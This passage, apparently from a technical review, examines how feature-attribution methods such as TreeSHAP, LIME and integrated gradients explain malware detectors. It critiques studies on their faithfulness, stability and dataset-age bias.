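In the tree, however, removing $S$ alone lowers the app's output from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of 0.8, and removing $B$ alone lowers it to 0.5, a drop of 0.4. These drops sum to 1.2, but the contributions must sum to 0.68, and removing both features lowers the output by only 0.8. Removing either feature also takes the output below the threshold of 0.6, so the "malicious" verdict needs both equally. Yet path-dependent TreeSHAP gives 0.56 to $S$ and 0.12 to $B$.

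The mismatch comes from an interaction. The tree's output is $0.1 + 0.4\,S + 0.4\,SB$, and the last term disappears if either feature is removed, so adding the two drops counts it twice. Redundant features cause the opposite error. If a tree flags every app that has at least one of two features, removing either one from an app with both doesn't change the score. In either case, a single number per feature can't both match the removal effects and add up to the score difference.

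### Interaction values as a partial remedy

SHAP interaction values separate the joint effect of two features from their individual effects. Relative to an empty app, $S$ has an individual effect of 0.4, $B$ has none, and their joint effect is 0.4. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, which gives 0.6 for $S$ and 0.2 for $B$. Adding the whole joint effect to each individual effect instead gives the removal effects, 0.8 for $S$ and 0.4 for $B$.

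With the 100 background apps as the baseline, the joint effect is 0.288 under the interventional rule and 0.16 under the path-dependent rule. Interaction values, like contributions, therefore depend on the value function.

The joint effects also cover only pairs of features. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is an empty file. For a file with all three, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, and each pair has a joint effect of 1/2. Subtracting half of each of its two joint effects leaves a feature with an effect of −1/6 on its own, although adding the feature never lowers the output. Adding back both joint effects in full gives 5/6, but removing the feature from the file lowers the output by 1.

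### Removing the highest-ranked features

Researchers usually test whole ranked lists. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, set the $k$ features with the largest contributions to 0 and measure the detector's score for the class it originally predicted:

$$DA_k = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)$$

They call this descriptive accuracy. The faster it falls as $k$ grows, the better the explanation. They also measure sparsity (how many contributions are close to zero), stability (how much the top features overlap between runs), running time, and whether a method gives a usable explanation for every input, which they call completeness. Other papers use that word for additivity. They assess robustness to attack only from earlier studies.

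All four detectors tested were neural networks. The one closest to Drebin used the same kinds of features but had two hidden layers of 200 units. The table shows its results. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's score back through its layers, and LEMNA fits a mixture of linear models around the file.

| Method | Area under removal curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Overlap of top ten between runs |
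|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.847 | 1 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.846 | 1 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.846 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.757 | 0.48 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.681 | 0.42 |
| SHAP (sampled) | 0.891 | 0.783 | 0.26 |

SHAP's poor result applies to the version that estimates Shapley values from randomly perturbed inputs, which is hard with thousands of features. Linear SHAP and TreeSHAP compute the values exactly and return the same list every time, so these numbers are weak evidence about either method.

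The removal test is also limited, because it uses only the order of the features. In the example tree, any method that ranks $S$ above $B$ produces the same outputs, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The contributions 0.56 and 0.12 therefore score the same as the 0.354 and 0.326 that TreeSHAP gives for the equivalent $B$-first tree.

Setting features to 0 also favours methods that measure from 0. In the linear example, an app without a launcher icon has a centred contribution of +0.76 for the missing icon, but the test can't detect this contribution because the feature is already 0. For a Windows file, a value of 0 may not mean "removed", since a compile timestamp of 0 is a date in 1970. Like the interventional rule, removal can also create feature vectors that no real file has.

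Warnecke and colleagues point out that sparsity makes an explanation more useful to a reader but is not evidence that the explanation is accurate. For the Plankton app, the linear SVM's ten largest contributions made up only 21% of the total. An explanation that showed only a few large contributions for that app would be easier to read but would misrepresent the SVM's computation.

### LIME

LIME appears in nearly every comparison because it works with any detector. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

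1. Make many copies of the file, each keeping a random subset of its features.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is its distance from the original file.
4. Select $K$ features with a Lasso, fit a weighted linear regression on them, and report the coefficients as the explanation.

The width $\sigma$ has a large effect, which is easy to calculate for the example tree. Let $D^2$ be the number of removed features, and suppose every subset occurs equally often among the copies.

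| Weight of a copy for each removed feature | $S$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same (very large $\sigma$) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| falls to a quarter | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| falls almost to 0 (very small $\sigma$) | 0.80 | 0.40 |

LIME reproduces the Shapley values measured from an empty app when its kernel width is large, and the removal effects when the width is small. Analysts who keep the software's default width get values between the two, probably without knowing it.

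No linear regression fits this tree exactly. With the largest width, the fitted line misses each of the tree's four outputs by 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the detector is strongly nonlinear even close to the file. They suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed copies and showing it to the user, which would be useful in any LIME explanation of a forest.

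Random sampling adds noise to LIME explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting one involves several sources of uncertainty. In Warnecke and colleagues' tests, which used 500 copies per file, two runs on the same Android app shared fewer than half of their top ten features.

Sparse 0/1 data cause a worse problem. The regression needs some copies that the detector puts in the opposite class. Warnecke and colleagues found that 5% was sometimes enough, but only 31% of the benign apps reached that share. Removing strings from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious, so the regression has almost nothing to fit, whereas removing a few suspicious strings from a malicious app readily makes it look benign. For one benign app, the sampled version of SHAP, which relies on the same kind of copies, returned all zeros. The problem is smaller for flagged files, so it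 mostly affects analysts who want to know why a detector let a file through.

### Checks on Android forests

In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020), Fan, Wei and colleagues ran similar tests on random forests. They used five malware collections of 1,260 to 9,133 apps each, 10,000 benign apps from Google Play, and 295 features that record whether an app contains certain API calls, permissions and system messages. Each forest had 100 trees, and F1 scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.98.

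One study compared LIME, sampled SHAP and LEMNA with two methods that return rules, Anchor and LORE. Anchor searches for a short list of conditions that nearly always preserves the verdict when other features change. LORE trains a small decision tree on perturbed copies of the sample and extracts a rule from it.

The five methods agreed very little. The average overlap between their top features stayed below 0.3 for every list length from 1 to 20. For one flagged app, LIME assigned a positive contribution to the permission to read text messages, while SHAP assigned it the largest negative one.

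Some disagreement is expected, because a rule may list features the app lacks and Shapley values depend on the background data. But an analyst who receives one of these lists cannot tell which kind of difference produced it.

| Method | Stability | Robustness | Seconds per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | about 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.5–1.1 |
| SHAP (sampled) | about 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.1–4.5 |
| Anchor | below 0.6 | 0.27 | 52–127 |
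| LORE | below 0.6 | 0.15 | 71–167 |
| LEMNA | below 0.4 | 0.14 | 2.1–2.6 |

To test stability, Fan and colleagues trained forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and measured how much the explanations of the same app overlapped. This differs from running a method twice on one detector, because the detector itself changes. LIME and SHAP did much better here than in Warnecke and colleagues' test, probably because explaining 295 features takes far less sampling than explaining thousands.

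The four forests were about equally accurate, but they may still have computed their scores differently, and an exact method would then report different contributions for each. So a method could capture the real reason for each verdict and still give different explanations for similar models, which Fan and colleagues argue it should not.

The robustness figures in the table come from a related task, assigning malware to families, and are averages over 36 families. An app's score is the average overlap between its top five features and those of apps the forest put in the same family, minus the average overlap with apps it put in other families. SHAP's results ranged from 0.875 for the mobiletx family to 0.097 for youmi, with Plankton also low at 0.105. If many contributions are nearly equal, as they were for the Plankton app under the linear SVM, tiny differences decide which five rank highest,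 so a low overlap doesn't mean the contributions are wrong. Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated so that they look harmless or no longer match how the detector reached its decision.

In the test closest to an analyst's concerns, Fan and colleagues changed the values of each method's top features and checked whether the verdict changed. Changing LIME's top features reversed the most verdicts. On the smallest collection, changing five features reversed the verdict for 71% of the malware, and changing more reversed nearly all verdicts. LORE came next, followed by Anchor and SHAP, which were about equal, and then LEMNA. The ranking was nearly the same when they replaced the forest with an SVM with an RBF kernel, a neural network or a nearest-neighbour classifier.

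LIME has an advantage in this test because its coefficients describe small changes to the file, whereas SHAP compares the file with a background. With a small $\sigma$, LIME's coefficients are the effects of removing individual features. The result is therefore good evidence that LIME's lists help an analyst find changes that reverse a verdict, but weaker evidence that LIME divides the score among the features more accurately than SHAP.

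Fan and colleagues also note that there are no correct explanations to compare the results with, because even experts can't identify all of an app's malicious behaviour. They are right about behaviour, but some detectors' computations do have correct explanations. For a linear SVM, the correct contributions from any given baseline are known, and for a forest, TreeSHAP computes the Shapley values that sampled SHAP only estimates. Fan and colleagues could have measured the errors of LIME and sampled SHAP directly by running them on such detectors.

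Yu (2024), in *Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection*, compared explanations across an SVM, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network. The consistency rate is the share of these four detectors whose explanations include a feature, averaged over all features that appear in at least one explanation. LIME had the highest rate, 69.94%. But a method that ignored the detector and always listed the same ten features would score 100%. Different detectors may rely on different features, so a high rate isn't necessarily good.

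Yu's soundness rate measures how much an explanation changes when features with the same value in every app are added. SHAP scored highest, at 97.41%, where the worst possible score is 37.5%. The test is a reasonable check for bugs, but it is easy to pass. A tree can't split on a constant feature, and replacing that feature with a background value changes nothing, so an exact interventional method would give it a contribution of 0.

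### Removal tests that hardly changed a verdict

Lu and Thing (2021), in *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?*, proposed a method based on portfolio theory and compared it with LIME and SHAP. Their first comparison used an SVM with an RBF kernel, trained on apps from the Drebin data, and BERT, a language model. They added permissions to malware until the detectors classified it as benign, then checked which methods attributed the mistake to the added permissions. This is a good design because the cause of the changed classification is at least partly known.

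LIME was the most reliable method. SHAP's performance fell sharply when an explanation had to credit a larger share of the added permissions to count as good. The new method did well only when the required share was small. On the SVM, the new method credited more than 40% of the added permissions in 58% of the apps, and more than half in 31%. Some of the added permissions may have had no effect, so a perfect method wouldn't necessarily credit all of them.

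The second comparison used an SVM and a random forest that detect malicious PDF files from 135 binary features. Removing the features ranked highest by either SHAP or the new method left about 99% of the verdicts unchanged. With SHAP's ranking, removing more than 48 features still changed almost no verdicts.

Warnecke and colleagues got a very different result with 135 features of the same kind. Their PDF detector's score for the original class fell as far as it could after they removed the 25 features that integrated gradients, gradients or LRP ranked highest. Their detector was a neural network, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that Lu and Thing's lists missed the features that mattered.

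For the new method, the formula itself offers an explanation. The program scales each feature down in 50 steps and records the relative changes in the score. It then chooses contributions $a_i$ that sum to 1 and minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\,\sigma_{ij}$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between the changes caused by features $i$ and $j$. An investor uses this formula to find the portfolio with the least risk, and it gives the most money to the shares that move least. If the changes are uncorrelated, a feature that moves the score twice as much as another gets a quarter of its contribution. Lu and Thing intended influential features to get large contributions, but the formula as printed does the opposite.

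The paper also reports the reverse test, which adds top features from malicious files to benign ones, and gives rates above 80% for short lists of features from SHAP. However, it defines the rate as the share of files that keep their original class, so a high rate would mean the added features had little effect.

A year later, Lu and Thing replaced the portfolio formula in *PhilaeX*. The new procedure first looks for features that bring the score close to 0.5, then adds others that move the score towards the original prediction, and fits a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Removing its top features changed more of the SVM's and the forest's verdicts than removing the earlier method's top features. In discussing the PDF tests, Lu and Thing compare the new procedure only with the earlier method, which is a low standard.

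### What a contribution can't show about small changes

Analysts often read a positive contribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers every method that has two properties, additivity and what they call linearity. Linearity means that when the score is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values have both properties.

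Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a score rises or falls with a feature near the file's value, and decides from the contributions alone. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of recognising a falling score, over all possible detectors with that behaviour, and the specificity the lowest probability of recognising a rising one. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

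A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

The proof uses the fact that a contribution also depends on the detector's outputs for background files, which may be far from the file in question. For example, a detector might use only entropy, and the file might have an entropy of 6.5, with half of the background files between 6 and 7 and the other half below 6.

| Output from 6 to 7 | Output below 6 | Contribution of entropy |
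|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |

A small change in entropy does not change the file's score in any of the three detectors, yet entropy's contribution is positive, zero or negative depending on the detector. Adjusting the outputs at entropy values far from the file's can also produce the same contribution for a detector whose score rises with entropy near the file's value and one whose score falls.

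The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a continuous range of values and some of the background lies outside the small range being examined. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the file with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Linear models are too simple for this, and most methods describe them correctly. Drebin's 0/1 features don't meet the first assumption. Trees produce steps instead of sloping lines, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but the entropy example consists of steps and has the same problem.

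The theorem concerns the worst detector in a large class, and contributions may be more reliable for real detectors, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average cases. For the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and under their conditions on the baseline, the contribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the functions. In experiments with neural networks on real data, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing when used to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments didn't include forests or boosted trees.

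They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. This takes little compute for malware detectors with 0/1 features. Measuring the effect of removing each of an app's 50 strings takes 51 runs, and an analyst can print these effects next to the contributions.

### Credit for features that don't affect the verdict

Contributions can also mislead about the verdict when every feature is 0 or 1. Consider a tree with two features, a threshold of 0, and four equally common kinds of app:

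| $X$ | $Y$ | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | malicious |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | malicious |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | benign |
| 0 | 0 | 7 | malicious |

For the app with both features, the Shapley values are 0 for $X$ and −1 for $Y$ under any of the three value functions. Yet removing $X$ changes the verdict to benign, while removing $Y$ does not change it.

Huang and Marques-Silva made this objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), using small classifiers that output only a class. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the verdict. In the table, $X = 1$ guarantees "malicious" by itself, so $Y$ is irrelevant. They found classifiers in which irrelevant features have nonzero Shapley values and relevant features have Shapley values of zero.

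A defender of Shapley values can reply that the contributions correctly explain why the app scores 1 when the average is 2. The average is higher because apps with neither feature score 7. If the contributions instead explain the verdict, coded as 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, $X$ gets +0.375 and $Y$ gets −0.125. The order is now sensible, but $Y$ still gets a nonzero contribution because a smaller share of the apps that have it are classified as malicious.

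A milder case occurs in the example detector when an app starts at boot but doesn't request the SMS permission. The missing permission alone guarantees a "benign" verdict, but interventional TreeSHAP still gives $B$ a contribution of +0.02. This is an error if a contribution is supposed to describe what guarantees this file's verdict, but not if it is supposed to describe averages over other files.

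Anyone who wants the second can change the value function. If $v(T)$ is 1 when the features in $T$ guarantee the verdict and 0 otherwise, $X$ gets 1 and $Y$ gets 0, but the contributions no longer divide up the detector's score.

### Feature sets that guarantee the verdict

The guaranteeing set can also serve as the explanation. Its feature values guarantee the verdict whatever the other features are, and every value in it is needed for that guarantee. For the example app, the tree's set is $S = 1$ and $B = 1$. The linear detector's set is only $S = 1$, because the app would score 0.1 even without $B$ and with the launcher icon.

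The smallest possible set is easy to compute for a linear detector. For each feature, the program calculates how far the score could fall if that feature changed. It then releases features in increasing order of this amount, stopping before the total exceeds the distance to the threshold. The example app's score is 0.6 above the threshold. Releasing $L$ can't lower the score, since losing the icon only raises it, and releasing $B$ could lower it by 0.5. Releasing $S$ as well could lower it by another 1.2, so $S$ stays in the set.

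For a single tree, the program starts with all features fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, it checks every leaf that the file could now reach. If any of these leaves gives a different verdict, the program fixes that feature again.

A forest is harder to check because the same feature may appear in many trees. A change that moves the sample to a benign leaf in one tree may move it to a malicious leaf in another, so the program has to look for a single combination of values that changes the overall verdict. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, translate this search into a logical formula for forests that decide by majority vote. Each time a feature is released, a SAT solver, which looks for values that make a formula true, searches for such a combination. If none exists, the feature stays released.

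The result is minimal in that no feature can be dropped, but another set may be smaller. If three trees each test a different feature and vote by majority, a file with all three features has three minimal sets, because any two of the features are enough to decide the verdict. Which set the solver returns depends on the order in which it releases the features.

Solvers can handle forests of practical size, but the search can take exponential time in the worst case. Checking a proposed set is also hard in general, because it requires showing that the set has no counterexample and that removing any feature would allow one. Forests that average their trees' outputs require a solver that can also add up leaf values, as do boosted trees.

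With Drebin's features, the length of the explanation is a bigger problem than the time needed to compute it. The guarantee must hold even if the app gains any of the strings that the explanation doesn't list as absent. Suppose a linear detector gives 100,000 absent strings a weight of −0.001 each, and the app's score is 2.75 above the threshold. At most 2,750 of these strings can be left out of the explanation, so it must state that the app lacks each of the other 97,250. Most of the combinations excluded this way would never occur in a real app.

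Allowing only removals makes the list much shorter, because absent strings stay absent. The guarantee is weaker but still covers every way of deleting the app's other features. Anchor instead accepts rules that hold for most perturbed copies. In Fan and colleagues' detection tests, its rules averaged between 2.9 and 5.4 conditions, few enough for an analyst to read easily. In the rule they print for one flagged app, five of the seven conditions concern API calls that the app doesn't contain.

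## What the contributions have revealed about malware detectors

A linear SVM's feature contributions are exact, so an odd contribution reflects something the detector computes. Researchers have used odd contributions to find out what Android detectors learned from their training apps, and much of it was specific to those apps.

### Names chosen by developers

Daoudi and colleagues, who objected that a raw weight doesn't show how much a feature matters, also retrained Drebin on newer apps. For each year from 2017 to 2019, they used 15,892 malicious apps, each flagged by at least six VirusTotal scanners, and between 175,327 and 297,272 benign ones. They rebuilt the original 2010–2012 data as closely as they could.

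In all four datasets, at least about 89% of the features were component names or network addresses. Developers choose these strings freely and can give a screen any name without changing what the app does.

To find out which features the detector needs, Daoudi and colleagues ranked them by SVM weight and added them one at a time until the F1 score reached 0.8. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data, merged the ten lists, and dropped every feature whose removal did not reduce performance.

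| Apps | All features | F1 | Reduced set | F1 | Names and addresses in the reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,230,854 | 0.979 | 19 | 0.908 | 21% |
| 2018 | 1,331,583 | 0.925 | 156 | 0.816 | 61% |
| 2017 | 1,486,191 | 0.928 | 158 | 0.846 | 60% |
| 2010–2012 | 389,957 | 0.944 | 188 | 0.822 | 77% |

A second search ranked features by how much information each one alone gives about the class. The 73 features chosen this way were enough to reach 0.972 on the 2019 apps. Nearly all of the strings are therefore unnecessary, but the full detector still uses many of them because the SVM's squared penalty spreads weight over redundant strings.

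Some of the 19 features for 2019, such as running a shell command or reading the subscriber ID, look like evidence of malice, but others, such as cancelling a vibration or stopping the media player, don't. Four of the 19 are component names. Daoudi and colleagues suggest that malware authors reuse code without changing the names in it, so a name can identify code from the training data. One malicious app was classified as benign after a single such name was changed, although the app worked exactly as before.

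A large contribution from that name would help an analyst find related samples, but it gives no information about what the app does.

### One family and one missing call

The detector for 2019 needed so few features partly because a single family, jiagu, made up 78.6% of the malware. Daoudi and colleagues think this explains the high scores for that year, since a detector that recognises jiagu catches most of the malware.

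Their numbers support a more specific explanation. The most informative single feature in 2018 and 2019 was the call to getSystemService, which nearly all benign apps contain. The share of malware without this call rises with the share of jiagu:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiagu's share of the malware | 28.3% | 50.2% | 78.6% |
| Malware without getSystemService | 24.9% | 61.4% | 82.7% |
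| F1 of a detector that uses only this call | 0 | 0.618 | 0.795 |

Jiagu is also the name of a commercial packer, a tool that encrypts Android apps to protect their code. If the developers used it on these apps, static analysis would miss most of the calls inside, and the absence of getSystemService would mainly indicate that an app was packed. Legitimate developers use packers too, so the detector could mistake their apps for malware in a collection where packing is more common among benign apps.

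The zero for 2017 comes from the class sizes. About 4,000 malicious apps lacked the call that year, but so did some 8,600 benign ones, so a detector with no other information makes fewer mistakes if it flags nothing. The same happened in the 2010–2012 data with the permission to send text messages. Of the malware, 53.4% requests it, compared with 4.3% of the benign apps, but only about 36% of the apps that request it are malicious. A feature can be the best single clue in a dataset and still not be enough by itself to justify flagging an app.

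### Explanations within a family

Daoudi and colleagues tested whether Drebin explains members of the same malware family by the same features, as one might expect if it had learned what characterises the family. For each app in the ten largest families in the 2010–2012 test data, they listed the five features with the largest positive weights. They then counted the different features across each family's lists, which would be five if the lists agreed perfectly.

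| Family | Apps | Different top-five features |
|---|---|---|
| DroidKungFu | 142 | 48 |
| Plankton | 118 | 32 |
| FakeInstaller | 98 | 48 |
| Opfake | 97 | 35 |
| Boxer | 69 | 25 |
| GingerMaster | 57 | 39 |
| BaseBridge | 48 | 30 |
| Iconosys | 38 | 20 |
| BatteryDoctor | 30 | 9 |
| Kmin | 27 | 11 |

These counts exaggerate the disagreement because a few unusual apps can add many features. The top-five lists of the 48 BaseBridge apps contain 30 different features, yet most of the apps share most of their top five. Agreement is also good for BatteryDoctor, but poor for FakeInstaller and Opfake.

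Arp and colleagues published an especially convincing average of feature contributions for the FakeInstaller family, with four of the top five features related to text messages. That average can be correct and still describe few individual members of the family well.

Drebin's weights are the same for every app, so two top-five lists differ because the apps contain different strings, although ties between near-duplicate features can also change which of them make the list. Daoudi and colleagues take this variation as a weakness of Drebin's explanations, but it reflects real differences between the files. The test does rule out using one app's top five as a description of its family.

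### The age of the training apps

Many Android detectors score 98% or 99% in published tests, and Liu and colleagues used explanations to ask why. They suspected the dates of the apps. Researchers often combine an old, well-known malware collection with benign apps freshly downloaded from Google Play. Liu and colleagues drew on 33,000 malicious and 132,000 benign apps from 2010 to 2020, and trained Drebin on balanced selections from different periods:

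| Malicious apps | Benign apps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

Accuracy passes 99% only where the malicious and benign apps differ in age. To see what the detector used in those cases, the researchers averaged the contributions of features that Google had added to Android or removed from it during the decade, counting deprecated features as removed. In this table, positive values push towards "malicious", and each pair gives the average for malicious apps first, then for benign apps.

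| Feature | Change | Malware newer | Malware older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to read external storage | added 2012 | +1.13, +0.03 | −0.18, −0.54 |
| Google's advertising screen | added 2013 | +0.59, 0.00 | 0.00, −0.92 |
| HttpPost | removed 2015 | −0.03, −0.10 | +0.38, +0.36 |
| getDeviceId | removed 2017 | −0.03, −0.05 | +0.44, +0.16 |

Every contribution changes sign when the malware is newer than the benign apps instead of older. The getDeviceId call is the most instructive example, because Drebin's designers listed it as suspicious and it fits the idea of malware that collects data about its victims. Its contribution looks like a sensible reason for an alarm in the detector trained on old malware, but the call counts as mild evidence of a benign app in the detector trained on newer malware.

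Liu and colleagues also counted how many apps had these features among their ten largest contributions. With old malware and new benign apps, 90% of the benign apps had an added feature in their top ten, compared with 49% when both classes covered all years. The share of malware with a removed feature in its top ten was nearly the same in the two cases, at 84% and 83% respectively.

The best evidence came from a further test, in which Liu and colleagues swapped the periods of the malware and the benign apps between training and testing. A detector trained on old malware and new benign apps classified only about 14% of apps correctly when tested on new malware and old benign apps. With the periods reversed, the figure was about 10%. Guessing would have given 50%, so both detectors had mostly learned to tell old apps from new ones.

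Tree-based models have this problem too. A random forest trained on old malware and new benign apps was 98.7% accurate. When Liu and colleagues explained its predictions with LIME, added features were in the top ten for 82% of the benign apps and under 1% of the malware. In another series, they kept the malware from 2010 and used benign apps from successively later years. Scores tended to rise as the gap grew.

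They name six published studies with such a gap. One is Fan and colleagues' comparison of explanation methods, which combined malware from 2010 to 2017 with benign apps from 2019 and 2020. The apps' ages may partly explain the high F1 scores of its forests, and some of the features that reversed the forests' classifications may have been markers of age. The original Drebin data don't have this flaw, because all the apps date from August 2010 to October 2012.

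Contributions were useful here because they showed a fault that wasn't visible in the accuracy figures, but they weren't enough by themselves. Liu and colleagues had to look up in Google's documentation when each feature appeared or disappeared, and an analyst who reads "getDeviceId +0.44" has no reason to suspect that the contribution reflects when the app was made.

### Even contributions and robustness

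Contributions might also show how easily someone could mislead a detector. Melis and colleagues, in their second study of Android detectors, started from the idea that a verdict resting on many features is harder to overturn than one resting on a few. They measured how evenly an app's contributions are spread in two ways. Sort the $m$ contributions $r_i$ by absolute size and let $F(k)$ be the share of the total absolute contribution in the $k$ largest. Then

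$$\mathcal{E}_1 = \frac{2}{m-1}\Bigl[m - \sum_{k=1}^{m} F(k)\Bigr], \qquad \mathcal{E}_2 = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}$$

Both equal 1 when all contributions have the same size. When only one differs from zero, $\mathcal{E}_1$ is 0 and $\mathcal{E}_2$ is $1/m$.

For the example app under the linear detector, the contributions 1.2, 0.5 and −0.8 give $\mathcal{E}_1 = 0.72$ and $\mathcal{E}_2 = 0.69$. Measured from the background mean, the contributions are 0.96, 0.41 and −0.04, and $\mathcal{E}_1$ falls to 0.35 and $\mathcal{E}_2$ to 0.49. The detector is the same in both cases, so evenness values are comparable only if they use the same baseline. Melis and colleagues used a baseline of zeros throughout.

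They tested five detectors on the Drebin data and on a newer set called Tesseract, with 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. Four detectors were linear: the usual SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression, and an SVM whose training limits the size of every weight. The fifth was an SVM with an RBF kernel. Their robustness measure averages $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the detector's loss on a malicious app altered to mislead it, over different amounts of alteration. These are the correlations between robustness and $\mathcal{E}_1$, with contributions from integrated gradients:

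| Detector | Drebin data | Tesseract data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Linear SVM with bounded weights | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 0.89 | 0.88 |

For the four linear detectors, gradient times input gives the same contributions and so the same correlations. For the RBF kernel, it gives a correlation of 0.80 on the Drebin data and 0.66 on the Tesseract data with $\mathcal{E}_2$.

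The plain gradient does not work for this purpose. A linear detector has the same gradient for every app, so no correlation can be computed. For the RBF kernel, the correlation with $\mathcal{E}_1$ is 0.04 on the older data and −0.78 on the newer. Anyone relying on the gradient on the newer data would have mistaken the least robust verdicts for the most robust.

The correlations are weak for ridge regression, at only 0.18 with $\mathcal{E}_1$ and 0.10 with $\mathcal{E}_2$. Melis and colleagues write that every correlation for integrated gradients and gradient times input on the Tesseract data has a p-value below 0.01, but their table lists the p-values for these two only as below 0.1. The calculations seem to use 100 apps, and in a sample of that size a correlation of 0.10 or more in either direction arises by chance about one time in three.

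It is also unclear which value of $m$ the correlations used. The set-up gives 1,000, but the evenness values printed for two example apps fit $m = 43$ and $m \approx 205$, presumably the number of features in each app. Absent features contribute 0, so if the correlations used 1,000, $\mathcal{E}_2$ could reach at most 0.043 for the first app and 0.205 for the second, and it would partly measure how many features an app contains.

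Each correlation also compares different apps under one detector, but Melis and colleagues hope that evenness will help engineers choose between detectors. They have only five detectors to compare, and one of them, the SVM with bounded weights, was designed to have even weights. That SVM held up best against altered apps, but its detection rate on ordinary ones was slightly lower.

The bounded weights also make the contributions more even. For one FakeInstaller app, the ten largest contributions under the RBF kernel range from 3.49% to 10.35% of the total and together cover 62% of it. Under the bounded SVM, which proved the most robust detector, they range from 3.39% to 3.51% and cover 34%. A top-ten list is therefore least informative for this detector, and the order of its first four features means nothing because they tie.

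Melis and colleagues did not test forests or boosted trees, which have no useful gradient. Both formulas work with any list of contributions, including those from TreeSHAP, but these experiments don't show whether evenness correlates with robustness in tree-based detectors.

### From sensible features to malicious behaviour

Researchers often end a paper on malware detection by plotting the largest SHAP values, finding that they look reasonable, and concluding that the detector has learned what malware does. Haneef, Singh and Kumar (2026) do this in *CAFE-GB*. Their method selects features by training LightGBM on overlapping chunks of 15,000 files and adding up each feature's importance over the chunks. On BODMAS, the best 100 of 2,381 Windows features gave 99.72% accuracy, compared with 99.77% for all of them. The researchers then plotted SHAP values for the top 20 features, on BODMAS and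 on an Android dataset, and concluded that these features are "behaviorally meaningful malware characteristics rather than spurious correlations".

The plots can't support this. Haneef and colleagues renamed the features F1, F2 and so on, and don't say which behaviour any of the top 20 represents. More importantly, as Mohseni and colleagues warned, a large SHAP value need not correspond to malicious behaviour: a spurious feature also gets a large value if the detector relies on it.

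The dates of the files in BODMAS are another reason for doubt. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, note that the malware dates from August 2019 to September 2020, while the benign files go back to 2007. The same mismatch misled Liu and colleagues' detectors, and the BODMAS features include the compile timestamp and the linker version. Haneef and colleagues split the files at random, so their test set has the mismatch too and can't show whether the detector used it.

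What would justify the conclusion? One requirement is a comparison between the top features and an independent record of each file's behaviour. Alharbi and Syed have published a plan for such a test on EMBER2024, without results so far. Two people will independently assign features to entries in public catalogues of malware behaviour. For each file, the behaviours behind its top features form a set $M$. A second set $R$ comes from capa, a tool that recognises capabilities in a program's code. The consistency score is

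$$C = \frac{2\,|M \cap R|}{|M| + |R|}$$

If the top features point to three behaviours and capa lists four, with two in common, the score is $4/7 = 0.57$.

A score like that is hard to interpret by itself, because some behaviours occur in most malware and would match almost any explanation. Alharbi and Syed will shuffle the assignment of features to behaviours, recompute the scores, and count only the excess over the shuffled scores as agreement. They will also report how many files have no top feature with a behavioural meaning. There could be many, because the format is full of byte shares and hashed bins.

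They caution that a high agreement score makes an explanation plausible without showing that the detector's decision is correct, because the capa entries are themselves the output of a tool. Their check of whether correct verdicts score higher than wrong ones among the files the detector ranks as most urgent would be more useful in practice. If they do, a low score could warn an analyst to distrust an alarm.

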